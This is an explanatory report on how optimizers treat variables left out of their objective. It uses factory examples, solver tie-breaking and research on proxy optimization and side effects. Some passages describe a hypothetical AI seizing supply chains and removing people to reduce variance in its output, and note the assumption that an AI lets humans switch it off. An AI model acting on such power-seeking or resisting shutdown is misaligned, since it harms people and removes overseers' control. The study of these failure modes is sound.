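# Variables Absent from an Optimizer's Objective: When They Are Left Arbitrary and When They Are Pushed to Extremes

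## What it means for a variable to be absent from an objective

Optimization means choosing, within some set of limits, the option that scores best on a measure called the objective. The objective almost never covers everything the choice affects. A bus company that plans its routes to minimize fuel use also changes how long passengers wait, how noisy particular streets are and which shop windows the buses pass. If the fuel total includes none of these, they are absent variables, meaning quantities that do not appear in the objective, whether or not anybody cares about them. A common argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence holds that a strong optimizer will push absent variables to extreme values. Its best-known statement is a single sentence by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

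In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the mythology around AI does more harm than the algorithms do. He thought the danger of a cheap assassination drone lies in the drone itself, whoever or whatever steers it. Russell (2014), one of 18 people who responded, wrote in *Of Myths and Moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables involved "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, Russell added, the solution may be highly undesirable, as in the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice.

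That sentence matters because the other two points in Russell's reply, that human values are very hard to pin down and that capable systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, don't show that a gap in the objective is dangerous. If omitted variables mostly stayed where they were or drifted to unremarkable values, an incomplete objective would usually be a nuisance that people could fix at leisure. But every omission is a hazard if those variables go to extremes, and a more capable optimizer makes it worse. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later gave the difficulty of writing objectives down completely and correctly as a reason to abandon AI's "standard model", in which designers build systems to optimize a fixed, known objective.

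The same idea is also called "fragility of value". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an assumption behind a core argument that AI is dangerous. The assumption is that if an accurate description of what people value is altered, and the world is optimized for the altered version, the result will be worthless by the original standard. The paper traces this use of "fragile" to a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

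Russell's sentence can be read in several ways because "often" and "unconstrained" are imprecise, and at least one later writer has had doubts about it. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, quotes the sentence and says its truth is not immediately obvious. In its example, an AI that builds widgets can make 10 with conventional methods, 15 with efficient ones, 30 with new inventions, 10,000 by controlling the world's widget industry, and 10<sup>60</sup> by controlling the world. An AI that maximizes the count without limit has reason to take over the world, but one that only has to make 15 seems to have much less reason to do so and might leave everything else roughly alone.

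The post then qualifies some of that reassurance. Suppose the AI's loss is the square of the difference between its count and 15, and chance events disturb production. The expected loss is then the variance of the count plus the squared difference between its average and 15. An ordinarily competent AI can bring the average to 15, but reducing the variance to almost nothing takes excess capacity, control of the supply chain and perhaps the removal of people who might interfere. So even a modest target can reward an AI for gaining a great deal of control, at least where it can do so.

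The discussion so far concerns how strongly the objective pushes on the variables it scores. A simpler question is why a variable outside the objective should move at all.

### A factory on a river

For example, a program runs a factory that draws its water from a river. The program controls three quantities: the factory's output *x*, the water left in the river *w* (from 0 to 10), and the hue *h* of the paint on the storage bins (from 0 to 360), which affects nothing else. Each unit of output uses up one unit of water and the river supplies 10, so *x* + *w* ≤ 10. In the status quo, before the program starts, the factory makes 4 units, 6 units of water stay in the river, and the bins are blue, at a hue of 200.

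The program's objective is *x* alone. A constraint is a limit that any plan must respect, such as *x* + *w* ≤ 10 or the range of the paint settings. The feasible set contains every plan that respects all the constraints. For example, making 4 units while leaving 6 units of water in the river is feasible, but making 8 while leaving 5 is not, because that would take 13 units of water. An optimum is a feasible plan that no other feasible plan outscores.

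That definition allows more than one optimal point. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, therefore defines a *set* of optimal points. The book includes the limiting case of a constant objective, where every feasible point is optimal because none scores better than any other. The factory falls between that case and a unique optimum. Its maximum output of 10 requires all the water, but the bins can be any color.

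| Quantity | Range | Status quo | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output *x* | 0 to 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Water left in the river *w* | 0 to 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Hue of the bins *h* | 0 to 360 | 200 | any value |

At the optimum the factory uses its whole water budget, 10 + 0 = 10. A constraint that holds with equality like this is called active. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. With 11 units of water the factory could make 11 units of output, so the shadow price of water is 1. A wider choice of paints would add nothing to output, so the shadow price of the paint range is 0. The lecture notes *marginal values* note that shadow prices are reliable only for small changes. If this factory's machines could make at most 12 units, each extra unit of water would add 1 unit of output until output reached 12, and nothing after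 that.

In this report, a free variable is an absent variable that can take any value in some range without changing the best achievable score. An extreme value is one at, or pushed toward, the variable's upper or lower limit. Textbooks use these words differently. For example, *A glossary of notation and terms used in 15.053x* (2016), from an MIT course, defines a "free" variable as one that may be positive or negative, and an "extreme point" as a corner of the feasible region.

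The optimum is also an idealization. Real processes favor better-scoring outcomes only to some degree, and that degree is their optimizing power. Cross and colleagues define it by starting with a probability for each possible state of the world. An optimizer with zero power leaves those probabilities unchanged. As its power grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states that score close to the maximum. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* raised to *k* times its score, where *k* is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to total 1. If two factory plans are scored by output and begin equally likely, one with an output of 4 and the other with an output of 10, the better plan becomes nearly twice as likely as the other at *k* = 0.1 and about 400 times as likely at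 *k* = 1.

### Three kinds of absence

Both the river water and the paint are absent from the factory's objective, but they are not absent in the same way.

The water is missing only from the objective. It still appears in a constraint that also contains output. Mistakes of this sort are common enough in practical planning to be listed in the error catalogue of *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for catching errors in optimization models written by language models. *OptArgus* gives the example of a workforce plan that omits the cost of firing people. The program then treats layoffs as costless and may fire and rehire workers repeatedly to adjust capacity. *OptArgus* describes the general consequence as overuse, since the solver does too much of a behavior that is too cheap because its cost was left out. That is right for layoffs, which are useful to the plan because they change its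 capacity, but it would not be right if the omitted cost were attached to something with no use in the plan.

The paint variable, *h*, does not appear in the objective or in any constraint that involves another variable. Its range is limited to 0 to 360, but that limit involves only *h*, so no setting of *h* makes any other quantity easier or harder to achieve.

A variable can also be missing from the optimizer's model of the world and still be affected by the optimizer's actions. Suppose the programmer had never thought about the river and had capped *x* at 10 only because the intake pipe carries no more than that. The program now contains no *w*, but it still sets output to 10, and the river still runs dry. If the pipe carried only 7, the program would set output to 7 and leave 3 in the river, a level that nobody chose. An engineer who read the code would find no connection between output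 and the river. Without a variable for river water, the program cannot search for further ways to turn that water into output, so whatever happens to the river is a side effect of choices made on other grounds.

This last sort of gap opens very early. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points out that modelers decide which variables to include before they write an objective or a constraint, and that values can drop out as they formalize the problem. A variable may be missing because nobody thought of it or because nobody could measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the measurement problem with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure,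 so the designers score only revenue and engagement quality.

The resulting objective is a proxy, which captures part of what the designers want and stands in for the whole. A proxy can look reliable until someone optimizes it. Suppose the factory's old records show that output and river level were both higher in wet years than in dry ones, so the two were positively correlated. Within any single year, though, producing more means taking more water from the river. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. It also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

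A proxy can also fail without omitting any variable. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. There are four possible settings, and one of them makes two trains collide. The agent's values match the humans' on the other three settings but give the collision the highest score, so optimizing them causes a crash. No variable is missing, because both sets of values depend on the same two switches. Cross and colleagues prove that, if people rate the possible states differently and none as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the training process tolerates even one wrongly rated state. The proof shows that such a proxy could get through training, but not how likely that is. They also credit the philosopher Sven Neth with the criticism that proxies that respond to everything people value, only more crudely, deserve study alongside proxies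 that leave something out, which are the kind Russell's sentence describes.

### Free, pinned or extreme

An absent variable can end up in one of three conditions. In one, the variable is free, as the hue of the bins is, because every hue is compatible with an output of 10. The bins will still have some color when the program finishes, and whatever selects it (a software default, a random draw, or the existing paint) is a tie-break.

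The water is at an extreme, since only *w* = 0 is compatible with an output of 10. *Edge instantiation*, a page on the AI-safety reference site Arbital, describes a system that maximizes the number of smiles and so shrinks each one to the smallest possible size. Size is absent from that objective but affects it, because smaller smiles leave room for more of them. The page draws from Russell the stronger lesson that "all unconstrained aspects" of a solution tend toward extremes. The paint on the bins is a counterexample if "unconstrained" has its everyday meaning.

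A pinned variable is one that the optimum fixes at a value inside its range, away from both limits. Suppose the factory's ore arrives by barge, and each unit of water left in the river floats enough ore for 4 units of output, so that *x* can be no more than 4*w*. Draining the river would now stop production. The best plan makes 8 units and leaves 2 units of water in the river. With less water in the river, the barges could not bring enough ore for 8 units, and with more, the factory could not draw enough water to make them. The plan leaves some water in the river even though the objective still contains no term for it.

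Changing the set-up, then, can move an absent variable from one condition to another without changing the objective. In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze, every unmentioned attribute falls to its minimum if the optimization converges. They get this result by assuming a constraint that tightens whenever any attribute rises. Anything people value that the objective omits therefore behaves like the river in the original factory, which runs dry, and not like the paint, which can be any color. The factory's objective omits both, so absence alone cannot explain the difference. The question is which conditions leave an absent variable free, which fix it at a particular value, and which drive it to a limit.

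## Absent variables with no link to the objective: why any value will do

The hue of the bins is the easiest absent variable to settle, because nothing else in the factory depends on it. Let *x* now stand for every quantity that the objective or a shared constraint involves (in the factory, output and river water together), and let *z* be a variable that appears in neither. Only its own range limits *z*. A plan is then a pair (*x*, *z*), and its score *f*(*x*) depends on *x* alone. The proof that *z* is free takes two lines:

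1. If (*x*\*, *z*) is optimal and *z*′ is any other allowed value, then (*x*\*, *z*′) is feasible, because no constraint on *x* involves *z*.
2. Both plans score *f*(*x*\*), so no feasible plan outscores the new one either, and it is optimal too.

Any *x* worse than *x*\* lowers the score whatever *z* is, so every optimum uses a best *x*. The optima are therefore all the pairings of a best *x* with an allowed *z*. In the factory, the best *x* is an output of 10 with no water left in the river, and the optima are all the plans (10, 0, *h*) with *h* anywhere from 0 to 360. Blue bins (*h* = 200) and red bins (*h* = 0) both appear in optimal plans.

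This also holds when the objective is nonlinear, when *z* is a long list of variables, and however capable the optimizer is. But the values *z* can take must not depend on *x*. If the factory could reach 10 units only by using a large bin that comes only in green, the bin's color would no longer be arbitrary.

The result also holds for an optimizer that only makes better plans more likely, such as the Boltzmann optimizer. Two plans that differ only in hue have the same score, so their probabilities grow or shrink by the same factor. If hue and output start out independent, optimization leaves the probability of each hue unchanged at any optimizing power. If they don't, the hue can shift even though it has no effect on output. Suppose the only two candidate plans are a blue factory that makes 4 units and a red one that makes 10. Favoring output then favors red, but only because there is no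 blue plan with equally high output. The effect disappears once the optimizer can choose output and hue separately.

*Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009) studies linear programs, which are optimization problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. It proves that almost every linear objective with an optimum has just one, at a corner of the feasible region. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all objectives, so coefficients picked at random would have no chance of producing a tie. But the hue has a coefficient of exactly zero because the programmer never wrote one, so all hues tie. Even a tiny coefficient could break this tie. If each degree of hue added a billionth of a unit of output, the only optimum would be at 360, unless repainting had some small cost of its own.

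### What settles a tie

The proof doesn't determine which color the bins end up. A tie-break does that, and it can come from several places.

The starting value can determine where an absent variable ends up. Gradient descent, the procedure behind most machine learning, starts with initial values for a model's numbers and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose a model predicts a quantity as *au* + *bv*, where *u* and *v* are inputs, and *v* is 0 in every training example. Changing *b* then changes no prediction, so the slope of the error with respect to *b* is 0 and *b* keeps its starting value however long training runs. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that in linear regression generally, gradient descent leaves unchanged any part of the solution that doesn't affect predictions on the training data. *Direction Matters* (2020) expresses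 the same fact in terms of distance, showing that when many solutions fit the data equally well, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at the one closest to where it began.

A default can also break the tie. Solvers for linear programs usually begin with presolve, a clean-up stage that removes the parts of a problem that are trivial to solve. *An ADMM-Based Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (2018) gives a presolve rule that fixes any variable appearing in no constraint at one of its bounds. *GPU-Accelerated Preprocessing for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (2026) still lists a version of this rule among the standard ones. Under this rule, the factory's bins get a hue of 0 or 360, both of which are red because hue is an angle on the color wheel.

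This complicates any test of Russell's sentence about extreme values. Such a solver would put the bins at an extreme for a bookkeeping reason unrelated to output, and someone who read only its answers might mistake this for evidence that Russell was right. The solver SCIP takes the shortcut further. *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (2023) explains that if a variable is absent from the objective and appears in a single constraint with the right curvature, then some optimum has that variable at its lower or upper limit. For certain constraints of this kind, SCIP therefore considers only the two limits. This does not mean that every optimum has the variable at a limit, and values in between may score just as well.

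Noise is the simplest tie-break. A program that draws a random number whenever plans tie could paint the bins any color at all.

The value of an absent variable can also depend on the solver's method. *Backing PDHG into a Corner* (Rothberg, 2025) describes how two standard methods for linear programs differ when many solutions tie. The simplex method returns a corner of the set of optima, while interior-point methods end at its center because they include a term that heavily penalizes solutions near a boundary. Without presolve, the simplex method would give the factory red bins and an interior-point method would give it cyan ones (hue 180), with an output of 10 in both cases.

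Solvers break ties in the same way when the tied solutions affect people. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, imagine a school with three places and five applicants, including twins who will only come together. The objective counts filled places. There are four ways to fill all three places, either with the twins and one of the other children or with the three others. A lottery that gives the last option a 40% chance and each of the others 20% would admit every child with a probability of 60%. When Demeulemeester and colleagues gave the problem to two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, at their default settings, both always returned the solution without the twins, whatever the order of the variables. The children compete for places, so the variables do have some links. But the school can be full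 with or without the twins, and a quirk of the software determines whether they get in.

Kidney exchange programs face such ties. They arrange swaps among pairs, each made up of a patient and an incompatible donor, and many different matchings can produce the same number of transplants. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) took 25 pools of 200 pairs each from historical data and compared ways of choosing among the largest matchings. When they left the choice to the solver, it almost always excluded certain pairs. A lottery designed to favor the pairs least likely to be matched gave those same pairs about a one-in-five chance of a match. Shuffling the order of the variables and constraints before solving did nearly as well.

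Chang and colleagues also simulated pools that new pairs join every 30 days, weighting matchings as real programs do. Shuffling, which changed only the tie-break, left the total number of matched pairs at about 1,243 over the whole run. But the average wait fell from about 111 days to 106, and the 90th-percentile wait among matched pairs fell from 333 days to 313.

### Left alone or redrawn

A tie-break can keep a free variable's current value or draw a new one, and whether the result is safe depends on which it does. Suppose people care about 50 free variables, all of which are currently acceptable. If the tie-break keeps their values, all 50 stay acceptable. If it redraws each one independently, with a 90% chance that the new value is acceptable, the chance that all 50 are acceptable is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. On average, 5 become unacceptable, even though none of the changes improves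 the objective.

For an even chance that all 50 values are acceptable, each redraw would have to be acceptable about 98.6% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the values are independent. If they were always good or bad together, the chance that all were acceptable would be 90%. The chance also depends on how many variables the tie-break redraws. If it redrew only 5 of the 50, everything would still be acceptable 59% of the time.

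The 90% is an assumption. The share of acceptable values depends on the variable, and is far higher for the color of a storage bin than for the color of a stop light. For homes, 90% is probably too high. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, observe that people want chores done because they want their house to be different, but that most of the ways it could be different are not very desirable.

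Whether an optimizer picks a new value for an absent variable depends largely on where it starts. A program that adjusts a running factory can leave the bins blue, but one that designs a new factory from an empty file has to choose a color. Gradient descent leaves the untouched number *b* at its starting value, but that value is often random, so keeping it may preserve nothing people had arranged. Random starting values are one reason two models with the same training can differ in ways the training objective did not measure.

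Random redrawing also produces values that look as though something had pushed them. If we draw 100 free variables uniformly across their ranges, each has a 2% chance of landing in the top or bottom 1% of its range, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A search of a finished plan will therefore usually find a variable near its limit, even if no variable has any link to the objective. The number of such variables is better evidence of a push. The average is two, and six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

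Even a large value can mislead, since a presolve default may put every free variable at a bound. A more reliable test is to fix the variable at another value and solve the problem again. The factory still makes 10 units with the hue fixed at 200, so the hue was free, but output drops to 4 with the river fixed at 6, so the objective was pushing on the water. Demeulemeester and colleagues apply similar reasoning to yes-or-no decisions about people, who may be selected in every optimal solution, in none, or in only some. A tie-break matters only for the last group, and a single solution from a solver can't show who belongs to it.

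### How far to trust the status quo

Leaving a variable alone is harmless only if its current value is acceptable. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to think it often is. When a robot arrives in a place where people have been acting, the paper argues, the state of that place "is already optimized for what humans want". In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vases on the way. But all the vases in the room are unbroken, and relatively few ways of moving around would have left them intact, so Alice must have been taking care. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) makes the same point with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one still knows not to knock it over, since someone plainly put a lot of effort into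 building it.

If that is right, the status quo is much better than a random draw, and an optimizer that leaves free variables alone keeps the benefit of that earlier effort. Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. It considers the histories that could have led to the present state and infers which preferences would best explain that state. They tested it in small grid worlds, where they supplied the rules of the environment and the list of features that might matter. A later paper with the same title as the AIhub article, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, addresses how to scale the method to more complex tasks.

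The argument is strongest for things that people could easily have changed and didn't. In one test, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. Its survival was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the algorithm gave almost no weight to keeping it intact. The robot's own route ran through the vase, and the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues had the algorithm assume that Alice might have started anywhere, including places from which the shortest route crossed the vase, its survival counted as evidence and the robot went around it. The evidence that Alice wants the vase unbroken also gets stronger the longer she has lived with it intact.

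A variable's current value can also be good even if nobody worked for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but it is there in spite of human action, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. This is a problem for a method that infers preferences from the state of the world, but less of one for leaving things alone, which keeps the oxygen whether or not anybody can explain why it is valuable.

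An optimizer may still change a variable whose starting value is good. The vase was in the robot's way, so unlike the hue, it was not a free variable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent indifferent to part of its environment might disrupt it badly for "even a tiny advantage". Repainting the bins offers no advantage. The status quo argument is a reason to value the present state, but the optimizer has no reason to disturb that state only when it has no link to the objective.

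### Decay through neglect

Some variables stay at acceptable values only because someone maintains them. Shah and colleagues built a test with a toy train that stops after running for 10 time steps without a new battery. Alice had been supplying the batteries and had already used one of her two when the robot arrived. The robot was rewarded only for standing at the purple door, so it went there and let the train run down. It did not interfere with the train, but its objective didn't include the train's power, so it didn't replace the battery as Alice had been doing.

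Penalizing the robot for changing things did not help. Shah and colleagues tried one penalty on departures from the starting state and another on making other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Both penalties applied to putting a battery in the train, so the robot didn't do it and the train stopped. Their own algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot delivered the second battery.

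"Leaving things alone" can mean holding every value fixed or letting every process continue, and these can conflict. In another test, the train moved by itself and broke if the robot stepped on it. The robot penalized for departures from the starting state broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Turner and colleagues explain that using the starting state as the baseline assumes that state was already arranged well, while using what would have happened if the agent had never acted assumes that the processes under way were arranged well. The second baseline allows a clock's hands to move, but it also allows a train to run down if nobody else will supply the batteries.

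Researchers who study side effects often use inaction as their baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they use it to measure and limit an agent's impact, not to judge how good the outcome is. An agent can therefore have no measured impact while something people value breaks down.

Suppose a foreman in the factory used to touch up the paint on the bins every spring, and the program takes over the foreman's job. The paint's condition is measured from 0 to 100, starts at 90, and loses a tenth of its value each year without attention. After ten years it is down to about 31 and still falling toward 0, while output is still 10. A free variable can therefore drift to an extreme even though the objective does not push it there.

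Whether indifference to a variable is harmless therefore depends on what was keeping that variable in place. A steel bin's factory colour will probably last without upkeep. But a cellar won't stay dry, a fire exit clear or a first-aid box stocked if the people who maintained them have left and their replacement has no reason to continue. If 5 of the 50 variables in the earlier example need such upkeep, leaving all 50 alone eventually spoils those 5, the same number that random redrawing would spoil on average.

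All this assumes that upkeep takes nothing away from production. If the hours spent touching up paint could go into production instead, upkeep and output depend on the same supply of labor, and letting the paint peel allows the program to increase output.

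## Shared budgets: how a constraint pushes an absent variable to its limit

When an absent variable uses a resource that the objective also depends on, such as labor or water, changing that variable changes the best score the optimizer can reach. We can tell from the rate of that change which way the variable will move and where it will stop.

Let *x* now stand only for the scored quantity, such as output, and let *z* be an absent variable that shares a constraint with it. The constraint is *g*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 0, where *g* measures how far a plan exceeds the budget. In the original factory, *z* is the river water *w*, and *g* is *x* + *w* − 10. Let *V*(*z*) be the best score possible when *z* is held fixed. The slope of *V* is the pressure on *z*. A positive slope means that a higher *z* allows a better score, and a negative slope means that a lower *z* does.

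When the constraint is active, the slope takes three steps to work out:

1. Each extra unit of *z* uses up ∂*g*/∂*z* of the budget. To stay within the budget, *x* has to fall by (∂*g*/∂*z*) ÷ (∂*g*/∂*x*).
2. An extra unit of budget would let *x* rise by 1 ÷ (∂*g*/∂*x*), which would add *f*′(*x*) ÷ (∂*g*/∂*x*) to the score. That amount is the shadow price, λ.
3. Each extra unit of *z* therefore changes the score by −*f*′(*x*) × (∂*g*/∂*z*) ÷ (∂*g*/∂*x*), which is −λ ∂*g*/∂*z*.

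So the pressure on an absent variable is the amount of budget it uses times what the budget is worth to the objective, with a minus sign because using budget lowers the score. Osborne's *The envelope theorem*, a page from an online mathematics textbook for economists, proves a version of this result for any number of choices and constraints. The general formula has one more term, the direct effect of *z* on the objective, which is zero when *z* is absent. Osborne assumes the optimizer takes *z* as given, but an optimizer that also controls *z* will move it in whichever direction raises *V*.

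*Optimization with an equality constraint*, from the same textbook, illustrates the shadow price, λ, with a bribe. A law makes a firm use equal amounts of two inputs, though the firm would earn more by using extra units of the second. An inspector offers to overlook a small excess, ε, for a payment. The firm would pay at most λε, or ε/3 with the example's numbers. If λ were 0, the firm would pay nothing, since breaking the law would not raise its profit.

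A budget with something left over has a shadow price of 0, because one more unit would go unused. Osborne points out in *Optimization with inequality constraints* that the shadow price can also be 0 when the constraint is active. So even if a plan uses its whole budget, the objective may not be pushing on the other variables that share it.

### The factory under different constraints

The factory's objective is still output alone in each row of this table. Only the constraints change.

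| Constraints | Pressure on the absent variable | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *w* ≤ 10 | −1 at every level | *x* = 10, *w* = 0 |
| *x* + *w* ≤ 10 and *x* ≤ 7 | −1 while *w* is above 3, 0 below that | *x* = 7, *w* anywhere from 0 to 3 |
| *x* + (*w* − 3)² ≤ 10 | −2(*w* − 3) | *x* = 10, *w* = 3 |
| *x* ≤ *s*/2 and *s* ≤ 16 | +½ at every level | *x* = 8, *s* = 16 |

In the first row, λ is 1 and each unit of water in the river uses one unit of the budget, so the pressure on *w* is −1 however much water is left, and *w* falls until it reaches 0. *Optimization with inequality constraints* maximizes *xy* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 6, and the answer is 3 of each. If the objective were *x* alone and *y* could not go below 0, the answer would be *x* = 6 and *y* = 0. In the original problem, *y* stays above 0 only because it raises the objective, which *w* does not do.

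In the second row, customers will buy no more than 7 units. The factory already makes 4, so meeting demand takes 3 more units of water and leaves at most 3 in the river. Once demand is met, the shadow price of water is 0. If the program can let water go to waste, a tie-break then decides where the river level falls between 0 and 3. Osborne warns about the case where exactly 3 units remain, in which the water constraint is active, because 7 + 3 = 10, even though an extra unit of water would not increase output.

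For the third row, suppose the factory returns its water to the river after use and is limited by 10 hours of machine time. Each unit of output takes an hour. The pumps work best at a river level of 3. Lower water brings in mud and higher water floods the motors, so at level *w* repairs take (*w* − 3)² hours. At a level of 5, repairs take 4 hours and leave time for only 6 units of output. Moving the river closer to 3 from either direction increases output, so the optimum pins it at 3. A pinned variable isn't pushed to an extreme, but here its value depends only on what suits the pumps, so fish that need a level of 5 won't get it.

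The optimizer raises smoke, in the last row, to its limit. Each unit of output gives off 2 units of smoke, and the chimney can carry at most 16. Because smoke appears in the constraint with the opposite sign, each additional unit of it allows half a unit more output. The chimney's limit also affects the river, because with output held to 8, the factory needs only 8 of its 10 units of water and output no longer depends on the other 2. A limit on one absent variable can remove the pressure on another, though it doesn't guarantee that the second is preserved.

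Sometimes *g* is highest in the middle of the range. Suppose trucks can cross a dry riverbed and barges can use a full river, but a partly full river delays both, which takes *w*(10 − *w*)/5 hours from the same 10 hours of machine time. The factory can then make 10 units with the river either empty or full, but only 5 units at a level of 5. The pressure at 5 is zero, even though output is lowest there. An optimizer that improves its plan in small steps would drain a river that started at 4 and fill one that started at 6.

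### When everything draws on one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the result in the first row. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of every one. A robot optimizes a continuous proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and strictly increases with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a state is feasible only if a cost function *C* is at most 0. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI-safety research, describes this constraint as a fixed, finite resource, which readers can think of as money.

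Their Theorem 1 states that if the optimization settles at a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled at a state where some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on it, but reduces *C*, because *C* is strictly increasing in every attribute. The robot can use the freed budget to increase an attribute the proxy does include, which raises the score, so the original state was not the best one.

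This is the shadow-price argument without the calculus. *C* rises with every attribute, so ∂*g*/∂*z* is positive for each one the proxy omits. The proxy always rewards more of the attributes it includes, so extra budget can always raise it. An attribute's absence from the proxy plays a smaller part; it only ensures that lowering the attribute doesn't reduce the proxy's value. The assumption about *C* gives the robot a reason to lower it, because doing so frees budget for the attributes the proxy includes.

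Suppose people care about three things at the factory: output (*x*), river water (*w*), and how pleasant the bins look (*p*, from 0 to 5). True utility is *x* + *w* + *p*, and the proxy is *x*. Pleasant paint costs the same as ugly paint, so *p* doesn't draw on the budget, which is still *x* + *w* ≤ 10. The model's other assumptions hold. The best plan drains the river, as the theorem predicts, but *p* can be anything from 0 to 5. The proof fails for *p* because making the bins uglier frees no water for output. If pleasant paint used even a thousandth of a unit of the budget, the theorem would apply again and *p* would be 0, although such a weak link may not affect a real optimizer.

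Requiring *C* to increase strictly in every attribute is also much stronger than saying that resources are finite. It excludes attributes that use no resources, like the paint, and attributes that free up at least as many resources as they use. If workers produce more in total when they get an hour's rest, rest loosens the budget, and maximizing output favors providing some. Many things people value are probably like this over part of their range. Health, trust and working roads, for example, all help to produce other goods.

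A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) called a different assumption unjustified, namely that human utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. But Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that only the proxy has to be strictly increasing for Theorem 1, so the theorem would hold even if people were indifferent to some of the attributes or disliked them.

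Neth also cites Russell's sentence about "unconstrained variables" as the intuition behind this line of argument. But every variable in the theorem is constrained, since each one appears in *C*, and the proof depends on this. Russell's sentence fits the theorem only if "unconstrained" means absent from the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation service with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 3, 6 and 7, for a total utility of 17. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, so total utility falls to about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. But if well-being could go below zero, as it plausibly can, this budget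 would push it to 0 rather than to its minimum, because squaring makes a large negative value use up as much of the budget as a large positive one.

### Needless destruction

Theorem 1 describes where the optimization ends, but not how much damage the robot does on the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two kinds of robot that differ in this respect. In both cases, a human checks on the robot at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off.

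The worst-case robot raises an attribute in the proxy at a tiny rate ε while it lowers an omitted attribute at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the factory's output rises by 0.01 per hour while the river falls by 100 per hour until it is empty. The proxy improves throughout, so this counts as optimizing it. Because the human can't rule out an even smaller ε, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off at once, and so gaining nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and unsurprising.

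Their "efficient" robot makes no change that it could undo without lowering its proxy score. More exactly, it moves to a feasible state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. It uses everything it takes from an omitted attribute to raise the proxy.

In the factory, raising output from 4 to 5 requires one unit of water. The efficient robot takes one unit and leaves 5, whereas the worst-case robot might take all 6. When demand stops at 7, the efficient robot leaves 3 units in the river and doesn't repaint the bins. So efficiency breaks ties in favor of the status quo. But it doesn't save any water in the original factory, because every unit there can be used to raise output.

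Neither assumption follows from the objective. Gradient descent has some of this efficiency, but a program that designs a factory from an empty file has no starting values to return to. Only a very odd design process would produce the worst-case robot, but the worst case shows that an improving score does not limit the accompanying damage.

With an efficient robot, the human can choose a proxy that helps, at least for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of budget, (∂*U*/∂*s*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*), where *U* is true utility and *s* is the attribute. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as people do, then near the starting state any gain in the proxy also raises true utility. In the recommendation service, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2*s*), so the scarcest attributes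 are the most sensitive. A service that starts with revenue at 1 and well-being at 7 should therefore optimize revenue. Cutting well-being from 7 to 6.9 frees enough budget to raise revenue from 1 to about 1.55. Once revenue is plentiful and well-being is scarce, the same trade lowers true utility, so the human should change the proxy before then.

Neth objects that this requires the human to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in every state. People use proxies because they can't do that. In a milder version, which Neth calls "chill optimization," the human only needs a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and stops the optimizer when they get worse. That seems workable for a public policy whose effects show up quickly. It is harder when the damage is delayed or when something else is making things worse at the same time. It also assumes an AI system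 will let people switch it off.

### When the limit is a bad place to be

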